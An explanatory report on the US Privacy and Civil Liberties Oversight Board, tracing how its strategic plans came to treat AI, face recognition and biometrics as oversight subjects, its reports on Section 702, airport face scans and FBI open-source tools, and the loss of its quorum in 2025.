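# The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board: its strategic plans and its turn toward technology and AI

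## How the Board works, and its plans before 2019

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB, or simply the Board) is a small independent agency of the US government. It checks whether federal efforts to prevent terrorism leave enough protection for privacy and civil liberties, and its members and staff can read classified material. That access makes its plans important to anyone following government use of AI, because outsiders can rarely see what software an intelligence agency runs, or on whose data, and few bodies can look inside an agency and report publicly. The Board scheduled a public forum on AI in counterterrorism for July 2024, according to a notice in Justia's *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. President Trump removed members in January 2025, and by April 2026 only one member remained, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702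 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

Artificial intelligence is a broad term for software that does tasks that otherwise require human judgement, such as recognising a face or summarising a document. Most of it now uses machine learning, in which a program learns its rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them. Data analytics, an older and broader term, means using software to search large collections of records for patterns and links.

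### From the 9/11 Commission to an independent agency

The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 reported in July 2004. Many of its recommendations would increase the government's presence in people's lives, for instance through shared intelligence files and standards for identity documents. According to PCLOB's *History and Mission*, the commissioners noticed that no office was responsible for reviewing how all these measures affected liberty. They asked for a board within the executive branch to do it. They also wanted the executive to bear the burden of proving that a power really improved security and that someone was supervising its use.

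The first two boards were weak. President George W. Bush created one by executive order in August 2004, made up of government officials and chaired by the Deputy Attorney General. That December Congress replaced it with a Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board inside the Executive Office of the President, the group of agencies that serve the President directly. The President could dismiss any of the five members at will, and only two needed Senate approval. *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (Hatch, 2012), a history written for the Congressional Research Service, reports that the Director of National Intelligence could override the board's requests for information on national security grounds. The members first met in March 2006. Fourteen months later one of them, Lanny Davis, resigned because his colleagues had accepted administration officials' heavy edits to the board's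 first report to Congress.

Congress rewrote the law in August 2007 and made the Board an independent agency. Under the 2004 text, the Board was to consider whether an agency seeking to keep or extend a power had "explained" that safeguards existed. The 2007 text changed "explained" to "established", which reflects some of the commission's original idea. The Board then had no members for more than four years. The old members' terms ended in January 2008, and the Senate confirmed nobody until August 2012, when four part-time members took office. The first chair, David Medine, followed in May 2013.

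### What the members can and cannot do

Section 2000ee of Title 42 of the U.S. Code governs the Board. The President appoints its five members to six-year terms with the Senate's consent. Only the chair works full-time. No more than three members may belong to the same party, and the President must consult the other party's leaders in Congress before choosing a member from outside the President's party. Three members make a quorum. The statute contains no clause on when a President may remove a member.

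The Board has two functions, oversight and advice. In its oversight role, it reviews agencies' existing rules, information sharing and counterterrorism actions in general. In its advisory role, it counsels the President and agencies while they draft or carry out laws, regulations and policies. Advice is attractive for new technology because it can change a programme before it is built. Outsiders may see little of this advice because it concerns drafts that agencies tend to keep private.

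The Board can obtain any executive agency's records, including classified ones, and interview its officials for both functions. If an official refuses unreasonably, the Board reports this to the head of the agency, who must provide access. Since 2015 the statute has excluded information about covert action from this access. To subpoena a company, a majority of the members must ask the Attorney General, who may decline, giving reasons in writing. The Board can therefore read whatever an intelligence agency holds about the analytic software it buys, but cannot itself demand the vendor's own files.

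The Board's statutory remit covers only counterterrorism, which limits its work on technology. The remit includes an agency's use of face recognition to screen for terrorists, but not the use of the same system to catch benefit fraud. Presidents have added a few minor tasks by executive order, on cybersecurity and the handling of intercepted communications.

The Board is also limited to making recommendations. In their first strategic plan, its members described it as an agency "whose power lies in its persuasiveness". It cannot halt a programme, fine anyone or block a purchase. If an agency goes ahead with a proposal that the Board advised against, the Board's remedy is to list the proposal in its next report to Congress.

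### Plans and projects

A strategic plan is the Board's public statement of what it intends to do over several years, arranged as goals, objectives under each goal, and strategies for reaching them. PCLOB's *Strategic Plans* page lists plans for 2016–2018, 2019–2022 and 2022–2026. Technology has a larger place in the last two. The members open an investigation by voting on a particular oversight project, not by adopting a plan.

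The Board's review of Executive Order 12333 shows that a project can be much narrower than a goal. The order, which President Reagan issued, sets the rules for intelligence work outside the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, the main statute on national security wiretaps. When the Board asked outsiders in 2014 what it should examine next, the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, included surveillance under the order among its suggestions in *Written Statement Regarding Short and Long Term Agenda* (2014). The members later voted 4–1 to review two counterterrorism activities under the order, run by the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA). The order governs a great many activities, some of which are outside the Board's remit because they have nothing to do with terrorism, according to Just Security's *The Investigation into 12333 Begins*. The Board planned to produce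 two classified reports and a public one. Rachel Brand, who voted no, worried that the public report would judge the whole order on the basis of only two activities.

The Board lacks a quorum when it has fewer than three members. Under the rules it adopted in October 2024, PCLOB's *Sub-Quorum Authorities and Operations When the Position of Chair is Vacant* (2024), staff may then continue only projects that a Board with a quorum opened. They may publish the results as a staff report if every remaining member agrees and the report makes clear that no quorum voted on it. Staff cannot start work on a subject that appears in a strategic plan but never came to a vote. The Board also cannot submit a new strategic plan to Congress until it regains a quorum.

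### The 2014 reports on large-scale data collection

Medine took office on 29 May 2013. A week later *The Guardian* began publishing stories based on documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. The disclosures became the Board's first big subject, and thirteen senators asked it to investigate two NSA programmes and report in unclassified form.

The first programme collected telephone records in bulk under Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act. The records covered most Americans' calls but not what anyone said. A special court renewed the order for them about every ninety days. Board members watched the NSA demonstrate the system, read classified court opinions and held a public workshop with a panel of technologists. PCLOB's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) notes that agencies had checked the facts but that nobody outside the Board had reviewed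 the substance of its analysis, which was a change from 2007.

The Board recommended ending the NSA's telephone records programme. All five members agreed that it had not proved useful in identifying unknown terrorists or plots, according to EPIC's *Oversight Board Calls for End of NSA Telephone Records Program* (2014), and a majority concluded that Section 215 did not authorise it. In an early statement about data analytics, the members unanimously warned that an agency that holds calling records in bulk and runs "powerful analytic tools" over them can learn very private facts about people. Their concern about what software could infer from records that look harmless one at a time applies to machine learning with little change. In 2015 Congress barred bulk collection under Section 215, which in the words of a later PCLOB report "effectively ended" the programme.

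The second programme ran under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which permits warrantless surveillance of non-Americans abroad. Each year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence certify the kinds of foreign intelligence they want, and the court approves the procedures without seeing the names of individual targets. The government then sends an identifier, such as an email address, to a US internet company, which must hand over the messages sent to or from it. The government also collects communications in transit from the companies that run the networks. Americans cannot be targets, but the government acquires their messages when they write to a target, and analysts could search the stored messages for a particular American.

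The Board was much more favourable in its *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2014). It said the information collected was valuable, found the core of the programme lawful and saw no evidence of intentional abuse. But it thought that certain aspects, including the unknown and possibly large volume of Americans' communications incidentally collected, pushed the programme "close to the line of constitutional reasonableness".

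One recommendation from that report shows how much the Board could achieve by persuasion. The Board asked the NSA to publish five yearly counts that would give some idea of how many Americans' communications it was acquiring and using, and the NSA accepted. Three years later, in *Questions for the Record*, Elisebeth Collins (2017), by then the Board's only member, told the Senate that the NSA had released two of them, which covered how often it searched for Americans and how often it passed on their identities. It had still not released the three counts that bore on how much it was acquiring, and Collins could only "continue to encourage" their release.

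### The 2016–2018 plan

The Board's first strategic plan, PCLOB's *Strategic Plan 2016* (2015), is dated 31 July 2015 and covers fiscal years 2016 to 2018. It has four goals. The first is effective oversight, and the Board promised to look outside the intelligence agencies as well as inside them, and to take up civil liberties as well as privacy. The second is advice, and the members wanted agencies to consult them earlier and more often. The third is to inform Congress and the public as far as secrecy rules allow, including by naming the subjects of the Board's reviews where possible. The fourth is internal capability, meaning staff, procedures, security and money.

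Technology appears under the fourth goal, as equipment for the Board's own use. One objective was to supply "reliable, effective, and secure technology solutions", with strategies on cloud services, mobile access and cybersecurity training. Another was to move the Board's classified and unclassified computer systems to a new address, because its building was due to be demolished in late 2016. The members did not mention AI, machine learning or emerging technologies, either as tools agencies were using or as subjects the Board should study.

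By then, the Board's members were familiar with technology, having spent two years reviewing some of the largest collection systems in existence. But the Board chose its major subjects by legal authority: Section 215, Section 702 and Executive Order 12333. It examined an analytic tool when the tool was part of a programme under one of those authorities. Nothing in the plan would have led the Board to follow a tool across agencies or ask what an agency was about to buy. The members expected that new counterterrorism activities might force them to change their priorities, but they did not elaborate.

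### The first loss of a quorum

Departures from the Board disrupted the plan in its second year. Medine had resigned in 2016, and another member's term had ended that December. When Patricia Wald, a retired federal appeals judge, stepped down on 7 January 2017, the Board had two members and no quorum. After Brand left in February, Collins was the only member, with a staff of about eight.

The Board could then no longer open new oversight or advice projects, make formal recommendations, hold public meetings or send Congress its twice-yearly report. Its public affairs officer described these restrictions in emails that The Intercept obtained and published in *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017). The Board also could not hire staff, because only a chair had that power. In January 2018, Congress allowed the remaining members to appoint staff if they all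 agreed.

Staff kept working on projects that the Board had approved before January. Collins could testify, brief Congress and advise any agency that asked, but only as an individual. In June 2017 Collins appeared before the Senate Judiciary Committee to discuss whether to renew Section 702. Senators could use the Board's long 2014 report, but the Board could not issue a new opinion as a body on the programme it knew best while Congress was debating its renewal.

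In December 2016 the Board completed a report on how agencies were carrying out President Obama's 2014 directive on personal information in surveillance, but the public did not see it until October 2018, after requests under the Freedom of Information Act. Gorski (2018), writing for the American Civil Liberties Union, blamed the Trump administration, which had refused to release the report, so the Board's missing members were not the only cause of the delay. The Board had also planned to publish a public report on Executive Order 12333 by the end of 2016, but had not done so when it lost its quorum.

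New members restored the quorum in October 2018, just after the plan's last fiscal year had ended. The Board had been unable to open any projects for nearly 21 of the plan's 36 months.

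## 2019 to 2022: technology becomes a goal in the strategic plans

Adam Klein (the chair), Jane Nitze, and Edward Felten restored the Board's quorum in October 2018. Felten was a Princeton computer scientist who had been a deputy chief technology officer in the Obama White House. The Board would have lost its quorum again if any of the three had left. In January 2019, they published a strategic plan for fiscal years 2019 to 2022, according to PCLOB's *Financial Report 2020*.

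The plan had five goals, in this order: advice, oversight, technology, transparency and the Board's own capacity. The 2016–2018 plan had put oversight first and advice second, and had used "technology" to mean the Board's own computers and phones. The new plan kept cybersecurity and similar internal matters under the capacity goal, while its technology goal covered technologies that agencies might use on other people.

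### The 2019 technology goal

Under Goal 3, the Board was to "offer insights" into how new technologies might shift the balance between government power and individual liberty. The members named facial recognition, machine learning and other forms of AI, and biometrics (identifying people by physical traits such as faces or fingerprints).

Goal 3's promise to "offer insights" is weaker than the "effective and timely advice" and "effective oversight" that the members promised in the first two goals. Those two goals are based on duties in the Board's statute, which includes no separate duty to study technology. To examine a particular system, the Board would still have to use its advice function or vote for an oversight project. Unlike the first two goals, Goal 3 does not mention terrorism, but a strategic plan cannot widen the Board's legal remit.

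The members wanted "rigorous independent consideration" of privacy and civil liberties, with views from inside and outside government, to accompany the potential deployment of a new technology. This more ambitious timing suits the Board's advice function, but it depends on agencies telling the Board about their plans early enough.

The Board needed people who could understand the systems, so its members aimed to have at least one full-time technical expert and, if needed, a Technology Scholar with a security clearance. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, had become the Board's first Technology Scholar in 2016. One full-time expert is very little technical staff for an agency that might have to assess face recognition at airports and the NSA's search software in the same year.

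### Outside reactions

Privacy groups wanted the Board to do more than offer insights. Before the Board's February 2019 forum on counterterrorism and privacy, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, sent the Board a list of requests. EPIC (2019) asked the Board to limit government use of facial recognition and establish safeguards for government use of AI. It also asked the Board to release its report on Executive Order 12333, reform Section 702 surveillance and monitor proposals for "smart" borders. The Board could publish a report, subject to classification, and monitor proposals, but it could only recommend the limits, safeguards and reforms.

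Some months later, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, responded to a "strategic plan" that it said the Board had released that week. EFF apparently meant a different document, because the projects it described come from an agenda that the Board issued on 1 July 2019. The Federation of American Scientists (2019) reported that this agenda covered active work in nearly a dozen areas. Another website reposted EFF's article in September 2019, which probably explains why some accounts date the plan to September.

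The agenda is better evidence than the plan of what the Board was actually working on. EFF picked out five subjects:

- the NSA's collection of phone records
- facial recognition and other biometrics in airport security
- the process for putting people on terrorist watchlists
- XKEYSCORE, an NSA tool for searching intercepted internet data
- the CIA's counterterrorism activity

The airport project fits the new technology goal most clearly, because the members had named both facial recognition and biometrics in the plan. The Board's reviews of XKEYSCORE and the CIA, which it called "deep dives", continued its older work on Executive Order 12333.

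EFF welcomed the agenda but warned readers not to be too hopeful too soon. It thought the Board had been too measured in 2014, when it made ten recommendations on Section 702 but still judged the programme sound at its core. EFF expected any new reports to take more than a year, though it thought they could become valuable evidence for Congress, especially when powers such as Section 702 came up for renewal.

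### The second loss of a quorum

Klein left in mid-2021, and the Board again had too few members to act. Felten and Travis LeBlanc, a lawyer who had joined in 2019, were the only members until February 2022, when Sharon Bradford Franklin took office as chair and Beth Williams joined. This period without a quorum lasted well under a year, much less than the previous one. Felten and LeBlanc could still hire staff because of the change Congress had made in 2018, but the next strategic plan had to wait for a quorum.

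### The 2022 technology goal

Franklin, Felten, LeBlanc and Williams published the 2022–2026 plan in May 2022, a few months before the previous plan was due to expire. Felten was the only member involved in both plans. Technology was still Goal 3, but the aim was now to strengthen the Board's own capabilities and knowledge.

The three objectives under the goal suggest that the Board was not scaling back its work on technology, although that wording alone could be read as a retreat from informing the country to training the staff.

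The first was to review how agencies use emerging technologies. Unlike the 2016–2018 plan, this gave the members a reason to start from a tool and ask which agencies had it.

The second was to recommend privacy-enhancing technologies, which let an organisation get a result from personal data while exposing less of it. Suppose an agency wants to know whether anyone on a watchlist is booked on a flight. Normally either the airline hands over all its passengers' names or the agency hands over its list. With a technique called private set intersection, each side scrambles its own names with a secret key and sends them to the other, which scrambles them again with its own key. The order of scrambling doesn't affect the result, so a name on both lists comes out identical, and the two sides can find the matches without reading the rest. The method doesn't correct a watchlist that contains the wrong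 people, so a Board that recommended it would still have to ask how names got onto the list.

The third objective was to get technical input. It included research on AI-assisted audit for the Board's own use, though the members did not commit to using such a system. AI could help with audits because an intelligence agency may log far more searches than human reviewers can read, and reviewers usually check only a sample. A model could rank the searches by how likely each was to have broken a rule, and reviewers could read the most likely violations first. The model would also miss some violations, and the Board would need to know which kinds before it relied on the ranking.

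| Goal 3 | 2019–2022 plan | 2022–2026 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Offer insights on how new technologies affect the balance between government power and liberty | Strengthen the Board's own capabilities and knowledge |
| Technologies named | Facial recognition, machine learning and other AI, biometrics | AI, biometrics, networked devices, quantum technologies |
| Technical expertise | At least one full-time expert; a cleared Technology Scholar if needed | Technical input, including research on AI-assisted audit |
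| Agencies' use of technology | Independent consideration to accompany potential deployment | Review of agencies' uses; recommendations of privacy-enhancing technologies |

The Board's interest in AI predates Franklin and the surge in public attention that followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Klein's Board had already mentioned AI, made technology a separate goal and planned to hire for it. The 2022 members added more specific work and raised the idea that the Board might use AI itself.

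They also made two additions that affect which technologies the Board would examine and what it would look for. One was a set of criteria for choosing oversight projects, which matter because a Board with one full-time member and a small staff can examine only a few programmes at a time.

The other was attention to unequal effects on racial and other groups. This matters for AI because a system that is accurate on average can be much less accurate for some groups. Some face recognition systems, for example, produce more false matches for some racial groups than for others, so they may send members of one group to extra screening far more often.

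The legal standing of that second addition is now doubtful. In a notice above all three plans, PCLOB calls them "historical documents" and says any part that conflicts with an executive order issued since 20 January 2025 is "inoperative and discontinued". The notice names two orders, one against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes and one on the government's definition of sex. It does not list the affected passages, but the language on unequal effects is the most obvious candidate.

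## 2022 to January 2025: the projects and statements of Sharon Bradford Franklin's Board

Sharon Bradford Franklin became chair in February 2022, after working on surveillance policy at the Center for Democracy & Technology and at New America's Open Technology Institute. She had also been the Board's first executive director. In The Record's *Privacy watchdog chair Sharon Bradford Franklin on the fraught surveillance renewal debate*, she recalled that "we barely had a website" at the time.

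### The projects Franklin inherited

In March 2022 the Board sent Congress its budget justification, the yearly document in which it asks for money and lists its current projects. The list included:

- FBI searches of Section 702 data
- facial recognition in aviation security
- domestic terrorism
- the FBI's use of open-source information
- a working group on AI and machine learning
- a workstream on emerging technologies
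- the process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws

Franklin had been in office for only a few weeks, and the Board had lacked a quorum since mid-2021, so most of this was probably her predecessors' work. At least two of the projects were almost three years old. In June 2019, the Board had announced its reviews of airport biometrics and the FBI's searches, along with a third on airline passenger data, according to EPIC's *Privacy Board to Review Use of Biometrics at Airports* (2019).

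The airport project looked at three uses of facial recognition, FedScoop reported: a pilot at McCarran airport in Las Vegas, Customs and Border Protection's programme for checking travellers as they leave the country, and Delta's "biometric terminal" in Atlanta. The Board planned to interview technology companies, academics and advocacy groups as well as the two agencies involved. Adam Klein, then the chair, stressed that the project was about airports, not facial recognition on street corners.

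That limit matters because the risk of a false match depends heavily on how many faces the software searches. It can compare a traveller with just the photograph on their identity document at a checkpoint, or with photographs of everyone booked on the flight at a boarding gate. With a street camera, it might have to search a database of millions. If the software wrongly matches two different people once in every 100,000 comparisons, comparing a stranger with 300 passengers has about a 0.3% chance of producing a false match, while comparing them with a million photographs would produce about ten. Congress could therefore learn little about police cameras from even a very favourable finding about boarding gates.

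Klein hoped to have "something useful" for Congress and the public by mid-2020. The Board had not published a report on the project when it lost its quorum in January 2025.

The project on open-source information probably came closest to agencies' everyday use of AI. PCLOB's *Current Oversight Projects* describes it as a review of how the FBI acquires and uses open-source or commercially available data to counter terrorism, and of the legal, policy and technological safeguards. Social media posts are the obvious example of open-source data. People can read only a small fraction of them, so agencies buy software that collects and translates posts, links accounts that seem to belong to the same person and flags whatever looks threatening. This software can easily mistake a joke, a song lyric or an angry post about a politician for a threat.

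The Supreme Court held in 2018 that the police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of someone's location records from a phone company. Government agencies have bought similar records without a warrant from data brokers, which gather them from phone apps. In March 2023 the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, told senators that the bureau had once bought location data derived from internet advertising but was no longer doing so.

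The item on software flaws concerned the vulnerabilities equities process. When an agency finds a flaw in, say, a popular phone, it can tell the manufacturer, who will fix it, or keep quiet and use the flaw to break into terrorism suspects' phones. If it keeps quiet, everyone else with that phone remains exposed to any criminal or foreign government that finds the same flaw. Officials from several agencies weigh these interests in private, so the subject suited a Board whose members could read classified files.

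The working group and the workstream were the only items devoted entirely to AI or emerging technologies. Unlike the airport and FBI projects, neither had a particular agency or system in its title. They look more like a way for the Board to educate itself, which was also the main aim of the technology goal in the strategic plan the members published two months later.

### The Board's priorities in 2023

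Richard DiZinno, a Republican, joined in 2023 and brought the Board to its full five members. That autumn, in her interview with The Record, Franklin named Section 702, domestic terrorism and Executive Order 14086 as the Board's top three priorities. None was a technology project, although ChatGPT had been released almost a year earlier.

Two of the three projects came with outside pressure. Section 702 was due to expire at the end of 2023 unless Congress renewed it, and an assessment from the Board would be much less useful after the vote. President Biden had issued Executive Order 14086 in October 2022 to persuade the European Union that Americans would handle Europeans' data with enough care. The EU's highest court had struck down the previous transatlantic data arrangement in July 2020, partly because of US surveillance. Under Biden's order, the Board was to check that the intelligence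 agencies' revised procedures matched the order's safeguards and to review each year, as far as feasible, how well the new complaints process was working. This was a lot of work for a small agency with one full-time member, and the AI working group had no comparable deadline.

The domestic terrorism project involved technology, though the Board did not organise it around technology. The Board divided the project into two parts. The first, on free speech, covered how the government distinguishes protected speech from terrorism, how it collects and analyses public online posts, how it tries to counter misinformation, and what it asks of social media companies. In the second, the Board wanted to know whether the government's efforts affected any group sharing a race, religion, political view or ideology out of proportion to the threat.

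The project's description reads like a negotiated text. At the time, Republicans were complaining loudly about officials who pressured social media companies, and Democrats had long worried about surveillance of Muslims and Black activists. The project covers both concerns, and its list of people who might be harmed includes both "historically underserved communities" and "politically disfavored groups". It also applies the 2022 plan's attention to unequal effects on different groups. The Board could well have found a biased algorithm through such a review, but only if an agency was using one against domestic terrorism.

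Franklin's Board also continued several projects that earlier members had approved. Only the airport project starts with a technology, out of all those on the Board's public page, which include a review of the Customs and Border Protection teams that question travellers about terrorism. Despite the 2022 plan, the members still mostly began with an agency, a legal authority or a threat.

### The Section 702 report and the party split

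The Board announced a wider project on Section 702 in a Federal Register notice in September 2022 (PCLOB, 2022) and issued its report on 28 September 2023. Franklin, Edward Felten and Travis LeBlanc supported the report in a 3–2 vote along party lines. Beth Williams and DiZinno voted against all of it and wrote a long separate statement.

The main dispute was about analysts' searches of the stored messages for particular Americans. The majority wanted Congress to require analysts to get approval from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, the special court that oversees the programme, before reading anything these searches found. Analysts would not need approval to run a search, which usually finds nothing, or to read the results in an emergency or when the American had consented.

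The two Republicans and the Biden administration objected that this would slow analysts down too much. Franklin replied to The Record that only 1.58% of searches for Americans in 2022 had found anything. That is a good answer to the worry that the court would get too many applications, but a weaker one to the worry about delay, because the searches that find something are also the ones where a delay could do harm. For those searches the majority relied on the emergency exception, and the two sides could reasonably disagree about how well it would work at night.

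Franklin preferred to emphasise what the members agreed on. All five thought the programme was valuable but needed significant reform, so none wanted Congress to let it lapse or renew it unchanged. She also pointed out that separate statements were normal for the Board, and that she had written one herself. In 2014 David Medine and Patricia Wald had used a separate statement to call for court approval of searches for Americans, and nine years later the majority adopted that position. But the 2014 Board had issued its Section 702 report together, whereas in 2023 two members refused to sign the Board's. Because the Board can only persuade, it lost some influence when its own members told Congress to ignore its main recommendation.

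Congress did not adopt that recommendation. In April 2024 an amendment to require warrants for such searches failed in the House on a tied vote, 212–212. Congress then passed the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act, which set stricter rules for certain FBI searches and required more training and reporting. The Act also expanded the programme in some ways, for instance by widening the definition of companies that must help with surveillance.

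The members agreed without much trouble on how the programme worked and that it was useful, but they divided over whether an outsider should have to approve a search before an analyst read the results. The same question comes up whenever software flags a person as suspicious, so the members would probably have found it no easier to agree on AI.

### The July 2024 forum on AI

The Board's most visible work on AI was a virtual public forum on 11 July 2024, which the members hoped would help them decide what their oversight of AI should cover. PCLOB (2024) announced the subject as the role of AI in "counterterrorism and related national security programs" and the privacy and civil liberties issues this raised, and invited written comments beforehand. The phrase "related national security programs" goes beyond the Board's counterterrorism remit, which limits its oversight projects but not its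 forums.

The speakers included government officials and three outsiders. Miranda Bogen ran the Center for Democracy & Technology's work on AI governance. Clare Garvie, a lawyer, was known for her research on how American police use facial recognition. Jamil Jaffer had founded the National Security Institute at George Mason University and had worked on national security law in the George W. Bush administration.

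EPIC, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, and Patrick Eddington of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, were among those who sent written comments. In *Comments of Patrick G. Eddington*, Eddington (2024) offered the members questions and suggestions, and said the views were his own and not necessarily Cato's.

Counterterrorism is an unusually hard use for AI because terrorists are so rare. A superb model might screen ten million travellers, 100 of whom are planning an attack, and catch 99 of the plotters while wrongly flagging only one innocent traveller in a thousand. It would still flag about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one in every hundred people flagged would be a plotter. Whether this is acceptable depends mostly on what happens to the people flagged, because a second look at a passport is a small burden but a place on a watchlist can affect someone for years.

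An overseer therefore needs to know a model's accuracy, how many people the agency screens with the model, what officials do to those it flags, and whether anyone later counts the mistakes. The Board was well placed to ask because it had access to classified records, and in 2014 it had asked a similar question about how useful the telephone records programme was.

It is less clear whether the Board could have examined the models themselves. An agency that buys software may never receive the data the vendor used to train it, and the Board could not itself demand that data from the vendor.

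The forum apparently never led to a vote on an AI project. The Board's current oversight projects do not include one, and the Board has been unable to open one since January 2025. The forum took place more than two years after the budget justification that listed the AI working group, and the members had only about six months left after it.

### Was the Board big enough to oversee AI?

In an analysis that Brewminate reposted, Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, and Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union argued that the Board, or something like it, was the natural body to oversee AI in national security. They noted that in March 2024 the White House's Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to test AI systems that could affect people's rights and to assess the risks, but exempted national security systems. Patel and Toomey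 argued that the exempt systems most needed oversight, and that the Board's authority already had roughly the right scope. It covers domestic and international counterterrorism programmes, both military and civilian, and excludes only covert operations. They also credited the Board with adding a good deal to public debate about telephone records and Section 702.

Their argument is strongest on access and independence. It is weaker on scope, because intelligence agencies use AI for many purposes besides counterterrorism, such as tracking foreign armies or looking for spies, and the Board has no authority over those.

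Patel and Toomey also thought that the Board was too small for the job and had too little technical expertise. Felten's background in computer science helped, but he was a part-time member with four colleagues and a full workload. The Board could get outside expertise by holding a forum or inviting comments, which works well for general questions about AI but much less well for a classified system that outside experts are not allowed to see.

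A bill introduced in 2021, H.R. 4469, would have extended the Board's authority to measures that use AI, but it did not become law. In its cost estimate, *AI in Counterterrorism Oversight Enhancement Act*, the Congressional Budget Office expected the Board to hire three more people, and estimated that the new staff and the extra reports the bill required would together cost an average of $500,000 a year.

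The estimated half a million dollars a year is very little compared with national security spending, so money alone does not explain why the Board stayed small. The proposal was also modest, since three more people could have written the reports and perhaps studied one or two systems closely, but could not have kept up with every agency that was buying AI for counterterrorism.

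## 2025 and 2026: what the projects produced after the Board lost its quorum

Franklin's Board lost its quorum in January 2025, within days of President Trump's return to office. The White House pressed the Board's three Democrats, Franklin, Felten and LeBlanc, to resign, and dismissed Felten and LeBlanc when they refused. Because DiZinno's seat was already empty, the only remaining member was Beth Williams, a Republican who had worked in the Justice Department during Trump's first term.

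Accounts differ on whether Trump fired Franklin or she was already leaving. The White House included her in its demand for resignations, but her time on the Board was due to end on 29 January, so a dismissal could have shortened it by only a few days. The loss of Felten and LeBlanc mattered much more, because they and Williams would have made up the three members the Board needs for a quorum.

### The lawsuit

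LeBlanc and Felten sued to get their seats back. The Board's statute has no clause on removal, so they had to show that Congress had implicitly protected them from removal at will. The Board's history helps their case, since the President could dismiss members of the 2004 board at will and Congress made the Board independent in 2007. According to a brief filed in the appeals court and published by the Brennan Center, at-will removal is inconsistent with that decision. But Congress has often written explicit protections for members of other agencies, and it could have done so here.

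A federal district judge in Washington ruled for the two members in May 2025. In July the appeals court suspended the ruling while the government appealed, and later paused the case to wait for the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Rebecca Slaughter was a member of the Federal Trade Commission, whose statute, unlike the Board's, lists the grounds for removal. Her case was about whether the Constitution allows such a limit on the President. LeBlanc and Felten also had to win that argument, unless they could persuade a court to treat a Board that only investigates and advises differently from an agency that enforces the law against companies.

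The Supreme Court decided *Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. The Board was still issuing staff reports that autumn, so the decision had not restored its quorum.

### How one member kept the agency running

Two weeks after the removals, Williams told a technology policy conference that the Board was "open for business" (*Keynote with Beth Williams*, 2025). She relied on the October 2024 policy, which let staff finish open projects and publish the results with her approval, including any recommendations to the intelligence agencies.

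The policy also confirms that a lone member can act in an individual capacity. Williams could ask agencies for documents, interview officials, publish white papers, advise the President and testify to Congress. She could not open a new project, but she said she could "lay the groundwork" for one. She suggested two possible subjects, which were whether the government had used counterterrorism powers to make banks drop customers it disliked, and how much access it had to Americans' financial data.

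Agencies were still cooperating at that point. Eight had sent the Board's staff hundreds of pages on how they were carrying out Executive Order 14086, the order on Europeans' data.

Williams had less control over which projects were open, but she could influence which ones moved fastest. She promised quick progress on the part of the domestic terrorism project on government pressure on social media companies, a cause she had pursued since 2022. She also promised to finish the airport project, which came out first.

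### Facial recognition at airports

Staff published their report on the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport checkpoints, on 9 May 2025, almost six years after the Board announced the project.

The most important recommendation was that travellers must remain free to refuse a face scan. This put the staff at odds with TSA's apparent plans. The Record, citing a summary from Senator Jeff Merkley's office, reported that the agency meant to expand facial recognition to 430 airports and "eventually make it mandatory". Merkley and other members of both parties had introduced a bill on the subject the day before. Staff also wanted more transparency, and better procedures to protect passengers' data and improve accuracy.

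A directive of the Department of Homeland Security, TSA's parent department, requires its chief privacy officer to review whether programmes like this one follow the privacy rules. Staff also found that the officer had never done such a review for facial recognition, according to EPIC's *PCLOB Staff Report Recommends TSA’s Facial Recognition Program Remain Voluntary* (2025). TSA had not published a schedule for reviews or promised to share the results with overseers. Because it was unclear whether the directive was still in force, staff recommended that the department clarify its status.

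This finding affects the recommendation on choice, because a right to refuse does little good if officers hurry people past the sign that explains it. Someone has to visit checkpoints to see what officers do.

The report covers less than the Board set out to study. According to PCLOB's project page, the project was to follow a traveller through "each phase of an air journey", and in 2019 it included the border agency's exit checks and an airline's terminal. PCLOB's *Events and Press* page describes the report as an examination of TSA's security checkpoints. The risk of a false match grows with the number of photographs searched, so the staff's findings may not hold for boarding gates.

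### The FBI's use of open-source information

The next report took even longer. The Board approved the project in January 2017, in what must have been one of its last votes before it lost its quorum on the 7th. Staff published PCLOB's *Use of Open Source Information by the Federal Bureau of Investigation* (2025) on 20 November 2025, after reading internal policies, sending the FBI several rounds of questions and watching demonstrations of its tools. They called it the first comprehensive government report on the subject.

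The public version is most useful for its account of the FBI's rules, which depend on how far an inquiry has gone. The bureau had never officially released many of these rules.

Before opening any formal inquiry, an FBI employee can search the public internet and paid databases if they have a "rational reason" connected to a crime or a threat to national security. The next stage, an assessment, requires a proper purpose and a clear objective, but no particular evidence and no supervisor's approval. During an assessment, employees can also set up automatic searches and, in some circumstances, open an online account under a false name. A full investigation requires evidence of a crime or threat, but the FBI can use every open-source method before opening one. At every stage, employees need consent or legal process, such as a warrant, to read posts that someone has restricted to friends.

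Staff described several commercial tools that FBI employees can use without an assessment. One is Accurint, a LexisNexis product that compiles a report on a person from sources such as driving records, property deeds, court cases and bankruptcies. The FBI does not know exactly which databases Accurint searches, because LexisNexis treats the list as a trade secret. That makes errors hard to trace. For example, if a report confuses two people with the same name, an agent may have no way to tell which record caused the mistake.

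Staff considered Clearview AI, Babel Street and ZeroFox the three most sensitive tools. Clearview AI uses facial recognition to match a photograph against billions of images copied from the web. Babel Street and ZeroFox search social media and other online sources. Staff investigated all three, but the FBI would not publicly release the details, which went only to the White House, executive agencies and Congress.

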